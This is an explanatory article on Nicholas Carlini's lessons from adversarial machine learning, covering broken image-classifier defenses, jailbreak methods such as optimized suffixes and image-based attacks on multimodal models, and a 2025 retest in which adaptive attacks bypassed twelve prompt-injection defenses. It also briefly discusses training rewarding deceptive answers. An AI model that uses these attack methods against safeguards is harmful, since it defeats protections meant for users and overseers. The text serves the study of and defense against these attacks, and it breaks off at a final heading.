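# Nicholas Carlini on what adversarial examples teach about jailbreaks and AI safeguards

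## Why defenses for image classifiers kept failing

Nicholas Carlini is a computer security researcher, formerly at Google DeepMind and now at Anthropic, known for breaking defenses for image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. In the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *The Adversarial Mind*, he estimated that papers he co-wrote had probably broken more of these defenses than all other papers combined. He draws on that experience when he warns that people who defend language models are repeating the older field's mistakes.

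The older field studies adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered on purpose, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets them wrong. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2024 talk to researchers who work on aligning AI with human intentions, Carlini showed a photograph of a tabby cat that a leading classifier labeled correctly with 88% confidence. After a change too slight for people to notice, the classifier labeled it guacamole with 99% confidence.

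Language models have related problems. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Safeguards are measures that limit misuse of a deployed model, such as refusal training, filters, monitoring or account bans. A universal jailbreak is a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across a wide range of forbidden requests. A prompt injection is a set of instructions that an attacker hides in material a model reads, such as a web page or email, to make the model act against its user's intent. Companies look for such weaknesses by red-teaming, which means paying or inviting people to attack a system.

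### How an attack on an image works

A security claim needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The usual threat model for images gives the attacker full access to the network, including its internal parameters, and allows changes to every pixel. The only restriction is that no value may change by more than 8 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. Researchers report robust accuracy, the share of images the classifier still labels correctly when an attacker may alter them within that limit. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result.

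"If you can train your model, you can attack your model," Carlini said in the talk. Training a classifier means adjusting its parameters, step by step, to lower the loss, a number that is high when the classifier is wrong. The gradient, a list of slopes, gives the direction in which to move each parameter. An attacker uses the same procedure but keeps the parameters fixed and moves the pixels in the direction that raises the loss.

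The standard version of the attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use it with steps of 2 and a limit of 8. In units of the 0–255 scale, the update is

$$\delta_t = \mathrm{clip}_{[-8,\,8]}\Big(\delta_{t-1} + 2\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\, L(f_\theta(x+\delta_{t-1}),\,y)\big)\Big)$$

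Here $x$ is the original image, $y$ its correct label, $f_\theta$ the classifier, $L$ the loss and $\delta$ the change so far. Suppose $\delta$ starts at zero, and brightening a pixel of brightness 120 raises the loss at every step. The pixel goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128. A fifth step would take it to 130, but clipping returns it to 128. A neighboring pixel that starts at 200, where darkening raises the loss, ends at 192.

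Changes this small matter because there are so many of them. A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color images, has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 numbers. Suppose, as a simplification, that moving one number by one unit shifts the classifier's score for the right label by only 0.001. Moving all of them by 8, each in its harmful direction, shifts the score by about 24.6. Random noise of the same size typically shifts it by only about 0.4, because most of the changes cancel out. This is why a classifier can withstand noise and still be fooled by an attack, and why a defense that removes or distorts the gradient can look so strong.

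### Three rounds of broken defenses

Defensive distillation was one of the first defenses researchers took seriously. It trains one network, then trains a second network with the same architecture on the first one's output probabilities ("80% a seven, 20% a one") instead of on plain labels. This was meant to make the second network overfit less and so have fewer blind spots. In a test on handwritten digits, it cut the success rate of existing attacks from about 95% to 0.5%.

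The real cause of that drop was arithmetic. A classifier's last step, the softmax, turns raw scores $z$ into probabilities:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(z,T)_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Defensive distillation divides the network's raw scores by a "temperature" $T$, which is set to a high value such as 100 during training and back to 1 in use. The network compensates by learning raw scores roughly 100 times larger. Two labels whose scores would have been 5 points apart are now 500 apart, and the losing label gets a probability of about $e^{-500}$, or $10^{-217}$. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds that to zero. The gradient becomes zero as well, so most attacks at the time could not use it to find a direction in which to change the image.

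In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) modified an existing attack by dividing the raw scores by the temperature $T$ before the softmax and making two other small changes. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of the digits against the defended network and 86% against an undefended one, so the defense had not helped. Within weeks, a longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), introduced three new attacks that succeeded every time, on digits and on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner also found that raising the temperature had no effect on how large a change their attack needed.

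Because altered images were proving hard to classify correctly, other researchers tried to detect and discard them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten such detectors from seven papers and defeated them all. Against an attacker who knew the detector, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. One detector added an "adversarial" category to the classifier and trained the classifier to use it. It caught 98.5% of altered digits when the attacker did not know about it. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the classifier and detector together, they succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger on average. The detectors had picked up traces of particular attacks, and an attacker who knows which traces a detector relies on can search for an image without them.

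In the third round, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were presented as withstanding an attacker with full access, and none came with a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradients that give the attacker no useful slope to follow. The paper's attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

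Some of the seven defenses used operations such as rounding, which have no usable gradient. The attackers ran the defense as normal but substituted a smooth approximation for that operation when computing the gradient. Other defenses added randomness, so the attackers averaged the gradient over many random draws. In a few, the computation was so deep that gradients shrank toward zero or became extremely large, so the attackers rewrote the problem in different variables. In each case, adversarial examples still existed, but the earlier tests had failed to find them.

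Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) report in *AutoAdvExBench* that by early 2025, researchers had shown more than thirty published, peer-reviewed defenses to be ineffective. Breaking a single defense no longer counted as a research contribution, so attack papers had to find a failure that many defenses shared.

### Carlini's method, applied to Sabre

All these breaks used an adaptive attack, which someone designs or adjusts to beat a particular defense, knowing how that defense works. A static evaluation instead tests a defense against a fixed list of known attacks. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Carlini explained that the difference is so large because the attacker goes second. The attacker only has to beat the defense that was actually built, rather than every possible defense, and can study it for six months first.

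To attack a defense, Carlini chooses a quantity to maximize and a procedure for maximizing it, starting with the simplest version of each because simple ones are easy to debug. His early attacks balanced the size of the change against its effect in a single formula. PGD replaced that with a hard limit on the size, which by his estimate works about 99% as well. If the attack fails, he checks whether the loss is flat, jagged or random, then looks for the closest match among defenses he has already broken. The designers' explanation of why a defense works is often little help, since it may have nothing to do with why attacks fail, as with distillation. For image classifiers, his first or second idea usually succeeds.

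That success rate is better evidence about novel defenses than about the whole field. Carlini said that he picks defenses that look odd to him and skips the many variations on adversarial training, which he expects to hold up.

In the 2024 talk, Carlini demonstrated this on one of the odd defenses. The defended classifier labeled 92% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Under the attack from the defense's own paper, its accuracy rose to 100%. Carlini then changed one character of the attack code to reverse the direction of its steps, and accuracy fell to 5%.

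He did not name the defense, but the details fit Sabre, which the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top security conference, accepted in 2024. Sabre removes noise from the input before passing it to a classifier. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) broke four successive versions of Sabre's code, which its developers revised after each of the first three breaks.

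| Version of Sabre's code | What misled the attack | Carlini's change | CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A wrapper that swapped a good gradient for a crude estimate | Removed the wrapper | 0% |
| First revision | A rounding step whose gradient pointed the wrong way | Added a wrapper | 0%, on a model Carlini trained |
| Second revision, May 2024 | Rounding to eight levels, with a gradient of zero | Skipped the rounding while searching | 0% |
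| Third revision, June 2024 | Unexplained; following the gradient raised accuracy | Added one minus sign | 4% |

The last row is the one in the talk. The paper gives 4% where the talk gives 5%. Carlini said on stage that the demonstration used only a subset of the images, which probably explains the difference. The 0% in the paper's summary is for earlier versions. The paper's 93%, which is easy to confuse with the talk's 92%, is the accuracy originally published for Sabre on CIFAR-10 under attack.

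Even without running any code, a reader could have known that something was wrong. An attacker may change each pixel by up to 8, and "up to 8" includes zero. Leaving the picture alone is always an option, so the worst permitted change is at least as bad for the classifier as no change:

$$\max_{|\delta_i|\,\le\,8} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\;\ge\;L(f_\theta(x),\,y)$$

A classifier that gets 8% of untouched images wrong can have a robust accuracy of at most 92%, because an attacker can leave those images unchanged. If its accuracy under attack is measured at 100%, the attack is badly designed, since it has been correcting the classifier's mistakes. More generally, accuracy under any one attack is only an upper limit on robust accuracy, and the limit is useful only if the attack is good.

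Sabre's published results already showed signs of a problem. On a set of spoken commands, accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under PGD with 20 steps. The paper also reported about 93% accuracy when the attacker could change every pixel by half the full range, which is impossible because a change that large can turn any picture into a uniform gray. GPT-4 identified both problems when Carlini gave it a published checklist and a screenshot of the paper, and he then checked its answers.

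Sabre's developers replied that it filters more strongly the more noise an input contains, so an attacked input can come out cleaner than an untouched one. That may well be how the filter works, but it doesn't make the measurement valid, because a real attacker would not add noise that helps the defense. They also said that by "adaptive attack" they had meant choosing the most effective available attack for each input, and that they had left attacks designed against Sabre for future work. Their evaluation was therefore static, and Carlini broke the defense in an hour or two.

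### What adversarial training achieved

In the talk Carlini anticipated the complaint that anyone can find a bad paper, and turned to the best work. Two of the nine ICLR defenses had not relied on obfuscated gradients, and both used adversarial training, which builds the attack into the training:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i|\,\le\,8} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\Big]$$

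In adversarial training, an inner loop searches for the most damaging permitted change to each training image, and an outer loop adjusts the parameters so that the classifier labels the changed image correctly. The inner attack has to be strong. Early versions trained against a single-step attack, and attacks with more steps broke them. The version by Madry and colleagues trained against PGD, and Athalye and colleagues could not push its accuracy on CIFAR-10 below 47%. Athalye and colleagues also listed checks for obfuscated gradients and noted that Madry's group had run all of them.

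In 2020 researchers introduced AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that made scores easier to compare. In Carlini's chart, the best CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack rise in a roughly straight line up to that year. If that trend had continued, they would have reached about 90% by 2024, but they flattened out.

Scores have risen a little since. Bartoldson and colleagues raised the record from about 71% to 74% in 2024 with a model trained on 300 million synthetic images. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) then raised it from 73.71% to 75.28% by suppressing small fluctuations inside a network that had already gone through adversarial training. That was still the top score in July 2026 among the 98 models that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected from RobustBench, the field's main leaderboard. The robustness comes with lower accuracy on unaltered images. The model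 labels 93.6% of them correctly, against 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier.

In September 2026, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* reported a higher figure, 76.63%, for a randomized classifier that doesn't use adversarial training. The evaluation used a variant of AutoAttack for randomized models, which averages the gradient over 20 random draws, so the result shouldn't be ranked with the 75.28%. Randomness was also one of the ways the 2018 defenses hid their gradients, and Carlini would want to attack a defense of this kind by hand.

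Part of the plateau may come from the task itself. In a small study with human volunteers, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people agree with the original label on only about 90% of the images produced by the strongest attacks on the most robust models, because the attack has changed what the other images appear to show. Carlini's remark that any five-year-old can tell the cat from the guacamole is therefore too simple for these attacks. Bartoldson and colleagues' projections for larger models also level off near 90%. Reaching human level with current methods would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end chips of the time. Carlini also allowed that the field may have set itself too hard a problem by assuming an attacker who knows everything and can change every pixel. Still, after more than nine thousand papers by his count, models remain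 about 15 points below human performance.

By the standards of machine learning, 75% is a good result. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Carlini called 70% "a remarkable achievement on top of 0". But 75% is a weaker result against an attacker who needs only one success and can choose among pictures. At 75.28%, the chance that at least one of four randomly chosen images can be made to fail is $1 - 0.7528^4$, or about 68%. Carlini compared a 75% defense to a malware detector that misses one sample in four, which nobody in computer security would call good.

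## How Carlini applies the lesson to language models

Carlini gave the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* in Vienna on July 21, 2024, at an alignment workshop that the research nonprofit FAR.AI held just before ICML, a major machine-learning conference. FAR.AI's report, *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024), gives that date and lists 129 participants. Its recordings page, *Vienna Alignment Workshop* (2024), lists the session under July 20, probably by mistake. Carlini said he was probably among those in the room who knew least about alignment. He had come to describe what might happen to their field if it followed the path of his own.

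### The argument of the talk

Carlini began by arguing that a model can look aligned without being aligned. GPT-4 declined when asked directly how to end all humans, but there were "a million and one ways" to rephrase the question and get an answer. Ordinary questions test a model's typical behavior, but a developer's promise that the model will never help with something dangerous has to hold for the worst input anyone can find, much as robust accuracy depends on the worst permitted change to an image.

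Image researchers had an easier version of this problem, with one label to preserve, an agreed limit on how much an attacker could change the image, and a standard way to attack. Carlini said a tester can find a classifier's mistakes automatically by following its gradient, whereas people have to look for a compiled program's bugs one at a time because it has no gradient. Even with these advantages, thousands of papers had brought little progress.

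He therefore advised alignment researchers to avoid any goal that is a "strict superset" of the adversarial-example problem, meaning one that nobody can reach without also solving that problem. He said researchers who choose such a goal are "going to lose."

Carlini said there were many ways to do this but did not name one. FAR.AI had already tried to work out which alignment proposals were exposed, in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Many proposals use a helper model to train or check a main model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, the helper scores the main model's answers, and training pushes the main model toward whatever scores highly, including answers the helper scores highly by mistake. FAR.AI rated the risk of the main model exploiting such mistakes as high for this method and low to medium for training on human examples,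 and found some risk in every proposal it considered. The ratings are subjective, but they show how an alignment plan can contain the problem Carlini described even if no outsider attacks the model.

### Three reasons language models are harder

Carlini's first reason was that "harmful answer" has no formal definition. An image label is either right or wrong, but nobody can write a function that equals 1 when a reply contains instructions for a bomb and 0 otherwise. Researchers therefore use crude tests. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) counted a reply as toxic if it contained a chosen word. They counted one attack as successful even though the model's reply followed the insult with a claim to be kidding and an offer to help.

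Even a perfect definition would not be enough for an automatic search. If almost every attempt scores 0, the attacker can't tell a near miss from a hopeless try. Researchers therefore use a stand-in objective that changes smoothly, usually the probability that the reply opens by agreeing to the request:

$$L(x) = -\log p(\text{agreeing opening} \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt. If an edit to the prompt raises that probability from one in a million to one in a thousand, the loss falls from 13.8 to 6.9, so the search makes progress even though the model would still refuse nearly every time. The stand-in often works because a reply that starts by agreeing tends to continue that way. But a model can agree and then withhold the harmful content, or give it without agreeing first. A harmful reply may therefore still be possible when a search fails on this objective.

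The third reason is that text is discrete. An attacker can follow the gradient on an image by changing pixel values slightly, such as from 120 to 122. Language models read tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a token like "cat" can't be changed slightly. The gradient may point to a value between tokens that no one can type, so the attacker has to try substitutions and see what happens.

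Carlini expected these difficulties to produce papers claiming robustness that nobody could define or test. Evaluation would depend on people "trying their best", without the automatic check that had at least exposed the bad image defenses.

Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's founder, asked whether discrete text might instead make defense easier, and Carlini agreed that it might. By his rough figures, an image classifier takes a million continuous numbers, while a prompt has perhaps a thousand words, each one of 100,000 possible tokens. That allows $10^{5{,}000}$ prompts. Changing each of a million image values by up to 8 in either direction allows $17^{1{,}000{,}000}$ images, or about $10^{1{,}230{,}000}$. But the number of possible inputs may not be a good guide to how hard defense is. The same calculation for one small CIFAR-10 image gives about $10^{3{,}780}$ altered versions, fewer than the number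 of prompts, and defending CIFAR-10 classifiers remains an unsolved problem.

Carlini replied that he could tell within two days whether an image defense worked, but he didn't think anyone could do that for a language-model defense. Someone might solve the easier problem of defending language models without anyone being able to confirm it.

### The 2023 experiments

Carlini had run into this difficulty a year before the talk. In June 2023, Carlini and colleagues tried to make three language models produce toxic words, using two automatic text attacks from earlier research, ARCA and GBDA. GPT-2 had no training as a chatbot, LLaMA had chat training but no explicit alignment, and Vicuna was a version of LLaMA with further training against toxic and otherwise harmful replies. The attacker could add up to 30 tokens. These are the success rates when the added tokens came after the user's question:

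| Model | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 84% | 16% |
| LLaMA | 61% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 8% | 1% |

When the added tokens came before the question, neither attack succeeded more than 6% of the time against LLaMA or Vicuna. Vicuna's alignment might have made it robust, or the attacks might have been too weak to find inputs that would work. To find out which, the researchers built test cases that they knew had solutions. They took text from Wikipedia, placed many token sequences in front of it and recorded which next token GPT-2 produced. After "Barack", for example, GPT-2 almost always continues with "Obama", but if the text before it opens a bracket, GPT-2 may close the bracket instead. The researchers chose continuations that appeared about once in a million tries and tested whether each attack could find a sequence that produced them.

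ARCA solved 11.1% of the puzzles and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, they solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. Both attacks usually missed answers that existed, so their failure against Vicuna was poor evidence that it was safe, though not evidence that it was unsafe. The puzzles were also harder than the original task, at least on GPT-2, where ARCA had produced toxic words 84% of the time.

Attacks using images gave a much clearer result. The researchers attacked Mini GPT-4, LLaVA and LLaMA Adapter, three open systems that accept images as well as text. They started from a random image and used projected gradient descent to change it so that the reply was more likely to begin with a chosen harmful phrase. The attack succeeded every time, including on a version of Mini GPT-4 trained with human feedback. The changes to the image were small, although the researchers had set no practical limit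 on their size.

The difference is that the system converts a picture into lists of numbers, which take the place of words in the prompt. These numbers vary smoothly with the pixels, so an attacker can compute the gradient from the reply back to the picture. They also don't have to match any real word. The image attack therefore proved that some internal inputs defeat the alignment training, but not that any typed text could do the same. Carlini and colleagues only conjectured that a better text attack might get harmful output from an otherwise aligned model.

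A month later, Zou, Wang and colleagues, including Carlini, confirmed the conjecture in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). They used small open models to generate suffixes automatically, and these suffixes succeeded up to 84% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but only 2.1% against Claude.

### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

Carlini and three researchers at ETH Zurich extended the talk's argument in a position paper, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025). They warn that another decade of work may bring no meaningful progress.

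They add that jailbreaks have no natural limit on what the attacker may change. An image attack needs a size limit because the right answer depends on the picture, and replacing a photo of a cat with one of a dog proves nothing. A harmful reply is unacceptable whatever the prompt was, so any prompt can count as an attack, and without an agreed limit researchers lack a common test for comparing defenses. Automatic search is also so inefficient on text that the strongest attacks often come from human experts.

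Researchers now commonly ask another language model to judge whether a reply is harmful. Such judges make mistakes, and many count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the reply is useless. An attack can also fool both the target and the judge, so the defense gets credit for stopping an attack that worked. At the extreme, a defense could use the judge itself as a filter and block every reply it flags as harmful, which would guarantee a perfect score. Companies also update commercial models without notice and patch them against published attacks, so a later researcher may be testing a different system.

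The problem of definition is smaller for prompt injection, because whether a model sent an email it shouldn't have is a fact that a test can record. But the test environment is harder to build, because it has to give the model realistic tools and tasks. Attackers can hide instructions in almost anything the model reads and spread an attack over several steps, while researchers often can't see the intermediate outputs they would need to improve an attack. Most attacks were therefore handwritten, and defenders mainly trained against the ones they knew. When the paper came out, few open models were good at using tools, which made results harder to reproduce than for jailbreaks.

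Rando and colleagues respond to the objection that newer models are clearly harder to attack by saying that average behavior may be improving while the worst case has barely changed. They recommend that scientific work focus on small, well-defined problems, as image researchers did, and argue that a field that can't solve those has little hope of solving the broad ones. That conclusion follows only if the small problems are part of the broad ones.

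### Does resisting jailbreaks include the image problem?

The two requirements look similar when written out. Let $f$ be an image classifier, $M$ a language model and $H$ a function that equals 1 for harmful replies, supposing someone could define it:

$$\text{images: } f(x+\delta)=y \ \text{ for every test image } x \text{ and every } |\delta_i|\le 8$$

$$\text{jailbreaks: } H(M(p))=0 \ \text{ for every prompt } p$$

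The jailbreak requirement has no size limit, which favors the attacker. But a language model can satisfy it by refusing everything, while a classifier that gave the same answer to every picture would score only 10% on CIFAR-10's ten categories. Refusing everything would make the model useless, but developers can trade some usefulness for safety by refusing borderline requests. Rando and colleagues discuss a related argument that jailbreaks are the easier problem because a classifier must still label a picture of guacamole "guacamole," while a language model never needs to produce certain outputs. They answer that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, which has no real counterpart in the image problem.

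The image problem and the jailbreak problem overlap a good deal, but neither strictly contains the other. A filter that sorts prompts into harmful and harmless is a classifier, and an attacker who gets a harmful prompt past it has found an adversarial example in text. If a model accepts pictures and its parameters are public, an attacker can do everything the image problem allows, without the limit of 8 on how much each pixel can change. Carlini's warning applies to a promise that no input will ever produce a harmful reply, even for an attacker with full access. It applies less well when a company runs the model on its own servers and the attacker can't compute gradients.

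An attacker may also need a forbidden answer to be good, whereas a wrong image label doesn't have to be useful to anyone. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, the host, Nathan Labenz, described an experiment in which a model had to write database queries without setting off detectors. The model could evade a detector at every layer, but then its queries were bad.

The image field's record may also make defense look harder than it is, because few people needed a solution. In a Berkeley lecture reported in Vaudano's *The security of LLMs*, Carlini said that adversarial examples had long been mostly an academic concern and that GPT-4 would have been identical if the field had never existed. Zou and colleagues note that companies almost never use the best image defenses, which are expensive, reduce ordinary accuracy and cover only narrow attacks. Language models have far more users and money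 behind them, which gives both defenders and attackers a stronger incentive.

### Adversaries and accidents

Many alignment researchers worry less about malicious users than about models that fail on their own. Carlini argued that testing with an adversary helps these researchers too, because a failure that an adversary can't cause won't happen by chance either.

This holds for the best possible adversary, who can always try random inputs, but not for every adversary a laboratory uses. In the 2023 puzzles, ARCA missed almost nine in ten of the answers that brute-force sampling found. Rare failures also matter at scale. One that happens once in a million conversations would happen about a thousand times in a billion, and a tester who tried ten thousand random conversations would have a 99% chance of missing it.

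An attacker's success doesn't show that the failure will happen by accident. An image classifier can withstand random noise and still fail against a coordinated change of the same size. Likewise, a successful jailbreak proves that a bad input exists, but ordinary users may never type anything like it.

Carlini gives the example of a model that happens to discover how to deceive its user, but training may push a model toward that discovery. If training rewards answers that merely look good to a helper model, it amounts to a search for deceptive answers, perhaps a more thorough one than a human tester would make. The tester's failure to find any would then offer little reassurance.

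### How Carlini's view has changed

In Vienna, Carlini said that the differences between images and language "mainly make your lives harder." He was more hopeful in a later guest lecture at Harvard, after he had joined Anthropic. According to notes by Cakar, a student in the course who paraphrased his answers, Carlini thought the problem was still really hard for language models, but not as hard as it was for images. His reasons were that attackers usually lack direct access to the gradients, and that the old image problem had been set up in a way that favored them.

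Both reasons are about the attacker's position, and neither implies that the models themselves have become robust. The first reason is also limited. Carlini said in the same lecture that attacks developed on one model often work on another, with success rates between 20% and 80% in his experience, so an attacker can sometimes use gradients from an open model to attack a different one.

He also spoke favorably of Anthropic's filters on prompts and replies, calling them "very much a patch", but one that worked in practice. Carlini worked for Anthropic and so had an interest in its product. But in February 2025, while still at Google DeepMind, he had already told the Cognitive Revolution interviewer that he would settle for layers of defense that worked even if nobody could explain why.

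In that interview, his median prediction was that models would stay about as vulnerable as they were and that developers would have to build systems that tolerate their mistakes. For example, the software around a model could block it from typing into any password box, whatever the model had read. At Harvard he described a more general design against prompt injection, in which one model has permission to act but never sees untrusted documents, and another reads the documents but can't act. If a document hides an instruction to send out bank details, the instruction reaches only the model that can't send anything.

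This is the most concrete form of the advice he gave in Vienna, since the protection doesn't depend on any model withstanding the worst possible input. But an assistant with fewer permissions can do less, and the approach does little against jailbreaks, where the harm is usually in the text of the reply.

Carlini was as critical of how defenses are evaluated as before. If cryptographers design a cipher to take $2^{128}$ steps to break, they call it broken when someone finds a way to do it in $2^{127}$, although either would take longer than the universe will last. He joked that in machine learning, a system counts as secure if an attack works half the time and broken if it always works. He added that a cryptography paper would be rejected without review if its evidence was that some people on Twitter had failed to break the scheme in a few hours. In 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues applied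 a stricter standard to twelve published language-model defenses.

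## Twelve language-model defenses retested in 2025

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and twelve other researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and elsewhere published *The Attacker Moves Second*, which tested attacks on twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attacks bypassed all twelve, with success rates above 90% against most of them. The developers of most of these defenses had reported rates near zero. The paper appeared in 2026 at USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference.

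Nasr and colleagues mainly criticize how developers test their defenses. Developers usually rely on static evaluations, or on a generic attack that uses little computing power and isn't adapted to the defense. Nasr and colleagues judged this worse than the practice in image research a decade earlier, when researchers at least had strong automatic attacks.

### How the attacks worked

The paper distinguishes three levels of access. An attacker may have the model's parameters and gradients, see only the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs, or see only the finished text. The researchers set no tight limit on the attacker's computing power.

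The researchers used four kinds of attacker. Each proposed a text, checked how close it came to succeeding, kept the best attempts and tried again. The gradient attack, which they used on only one defense, chose replacement words using the model's gradients. In the reinforcement-learning attack, an attacker model made five attempts per session, with 32 sessions for each case, and training then made its higher-scoring attempts more likely. The attacker model also received the methods section of the paper that introduced the defense.

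The search attack needs no training. One model writes new candidates after reading a selection of earlier ones, and another grades each result from 1 to 10, so the search can build on attempts that almost worked. The search stops after 800 queries. The fourth attack came from a public contest with more than 500 entrants and $20,000 in prizes.

Most of the tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model carries out office and travel tasks with simulated tools such as email and a calendar. The attacker controls some of the text the model reads and succeeds if the model takes a particular unwanted action. The researchers used 80 of these scenarios for the search attack.

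### Why each kind of defense failed

Three of the defenses add words to the prompt. Spotlighting marks untrusted text so that the model can distinguish it from the user's instructions. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. RPO adds a passage optimized to make the model refuse harmful requests. The attacker's words still reach the model, though, and an attacker who can keep rewording them will usually find a version that works despite the added text.

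Three other defenses retrain the model. StruQ and MetaSecAlign train it to follow instructions only from the part of its input marked as trusted, and Circuit Breakers trains it to stop when it starts to produce harmful content. Attacks using reinforcement learning beat StruQ in every case tested and Circuit Breakers on 100% of a standard set of harmful requests. Nasr and colleagues attribute the failures to training against a fixed set of attacks. Image researchers had made the same mistake before they began running a strong attack during training.

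Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters, separate models that flag suspicious text. At least the first three are small classifiers trained on known attacks and harmless text. Many successful injections looked like routine business messages, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of legitimate text.

The last two defenses rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and flags the text if the model fails. The reinforcement-learning attack found text that passed this check and still redirected the model to the attacker's task, with over 80% accuracy. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the same actions appear in both runs, the untrusted text must have caused them. Against a Llama model,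 the search found injections that took effect only in the run with the user's request 76% of the time without information about MELON, and 95% of the time with it.

The table shows the AgentDojo results. MetaSecAlign is itself a model, while the other defenses protected Gemini 2.5 Pro. The "fixed attack" is AgentDojo's standard injection, which the researchers ran themselves.

| Defense | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds | Median queries to succeed | Ordinary tasks completed |
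|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| MetaSecAlign | 5% (developers reported 2%) | 96% | 37 | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

MetaSecAlign, PIGuard and MELON best illustrate the paper's main criticism, since they stopped nearly all the fixed attacks but few of the adaptive ones. Spotlighting, PromptGuard and Model Armor barely reduced the success of even the fixed attacks on this model. PIGuard was the most resistant filter, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

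The underlying model mattered as much as the defense. GPT-5 Mini with no added defense stopped every fixed attack, but the search succeeded against it in 75% of scenarios. That rate was 47% with Spotlighting added and 81% with Protect AI added.

### People against the search

The contest and the search attack shared 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and at least one contestant succeeded in each. The contestants were not told whether a defense was present.

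That comparison is between up to several hundred people and a single run of the search. If each of 400 people had only a 1% chance of beating a scenario, the chance that at least one would succeed is $1-0.99^{400}$, or about 98%. Only three contestants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The result is good evidence that people may still break a defense that survives an automatic attack, but weak evidence that a typical human attacker is better than the search.

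### How much weight the numbers can bear

The retest is easier to criticize for the access it gave the attacker than for allowing 800 queries. The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, and against Gemini the median successful attack took between 13 and 46. Against the filters, the attacker received the filter's confidence score after each attempt and could fail hundreds of times without losing an account. Someone who plants an injection in a web page usually can't watch the victim's assistant read it, though they may be able to rehearse on a copy of the same product.

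The twelve results also can't be ranked against each other, because the researchers used different benchmarks, attacks and measures of success for different defenses. Most of the defenses came from academic papers or were freely available tools. Model Armor is a commercial product, but the researchers tested it as a single filter, without the monitoring and account bans a company might add. They left out designs such as CaMeL, which decide on a plan before reading untrusted text, because most of these attacks would certainly fail against them. The researchers note that such designs suit only some tasks.

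Nasr and colleagues write that their attacks still worked "even when multiple guardrails are combined," but the results in their appendices support a narrower claim. Each result pairs one model with one added defense, and none uses two filters in a row. The closest case is a filter added to MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. Adding PIGuard lowered the search's success rate against MetaSecAlign from 96% to 64% and raised the median number of queries from 37 to 93. But the rate was about the same, 61%, when PIGuard was added to an ordinary Llama model, so MetaSecAlign's training added no measurable protection beyond the filter's. This evidence leaves open how well several different filters work together.

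The paper acknowledges that filters are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attackers. In the contest, MELON cut the share of successful submissions against one version of Gemini from 11.1% to 0.4%, so it made attackers work harder, although they eventually got past it. Those rates are rough, because contestants put different amounts of effort into different challenges. The success rate rose for four of the six models when Spotlighting was switched on.

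Filters can do better when the forbidden output is easy to specify. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets from nine defended setups. The attacker eventually broke every defense that relied on the model to protect itself. Ordinary code that checked each reply before the user saw it let no secret through in 15,000 attacks.

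### A reply from two defenses' developers

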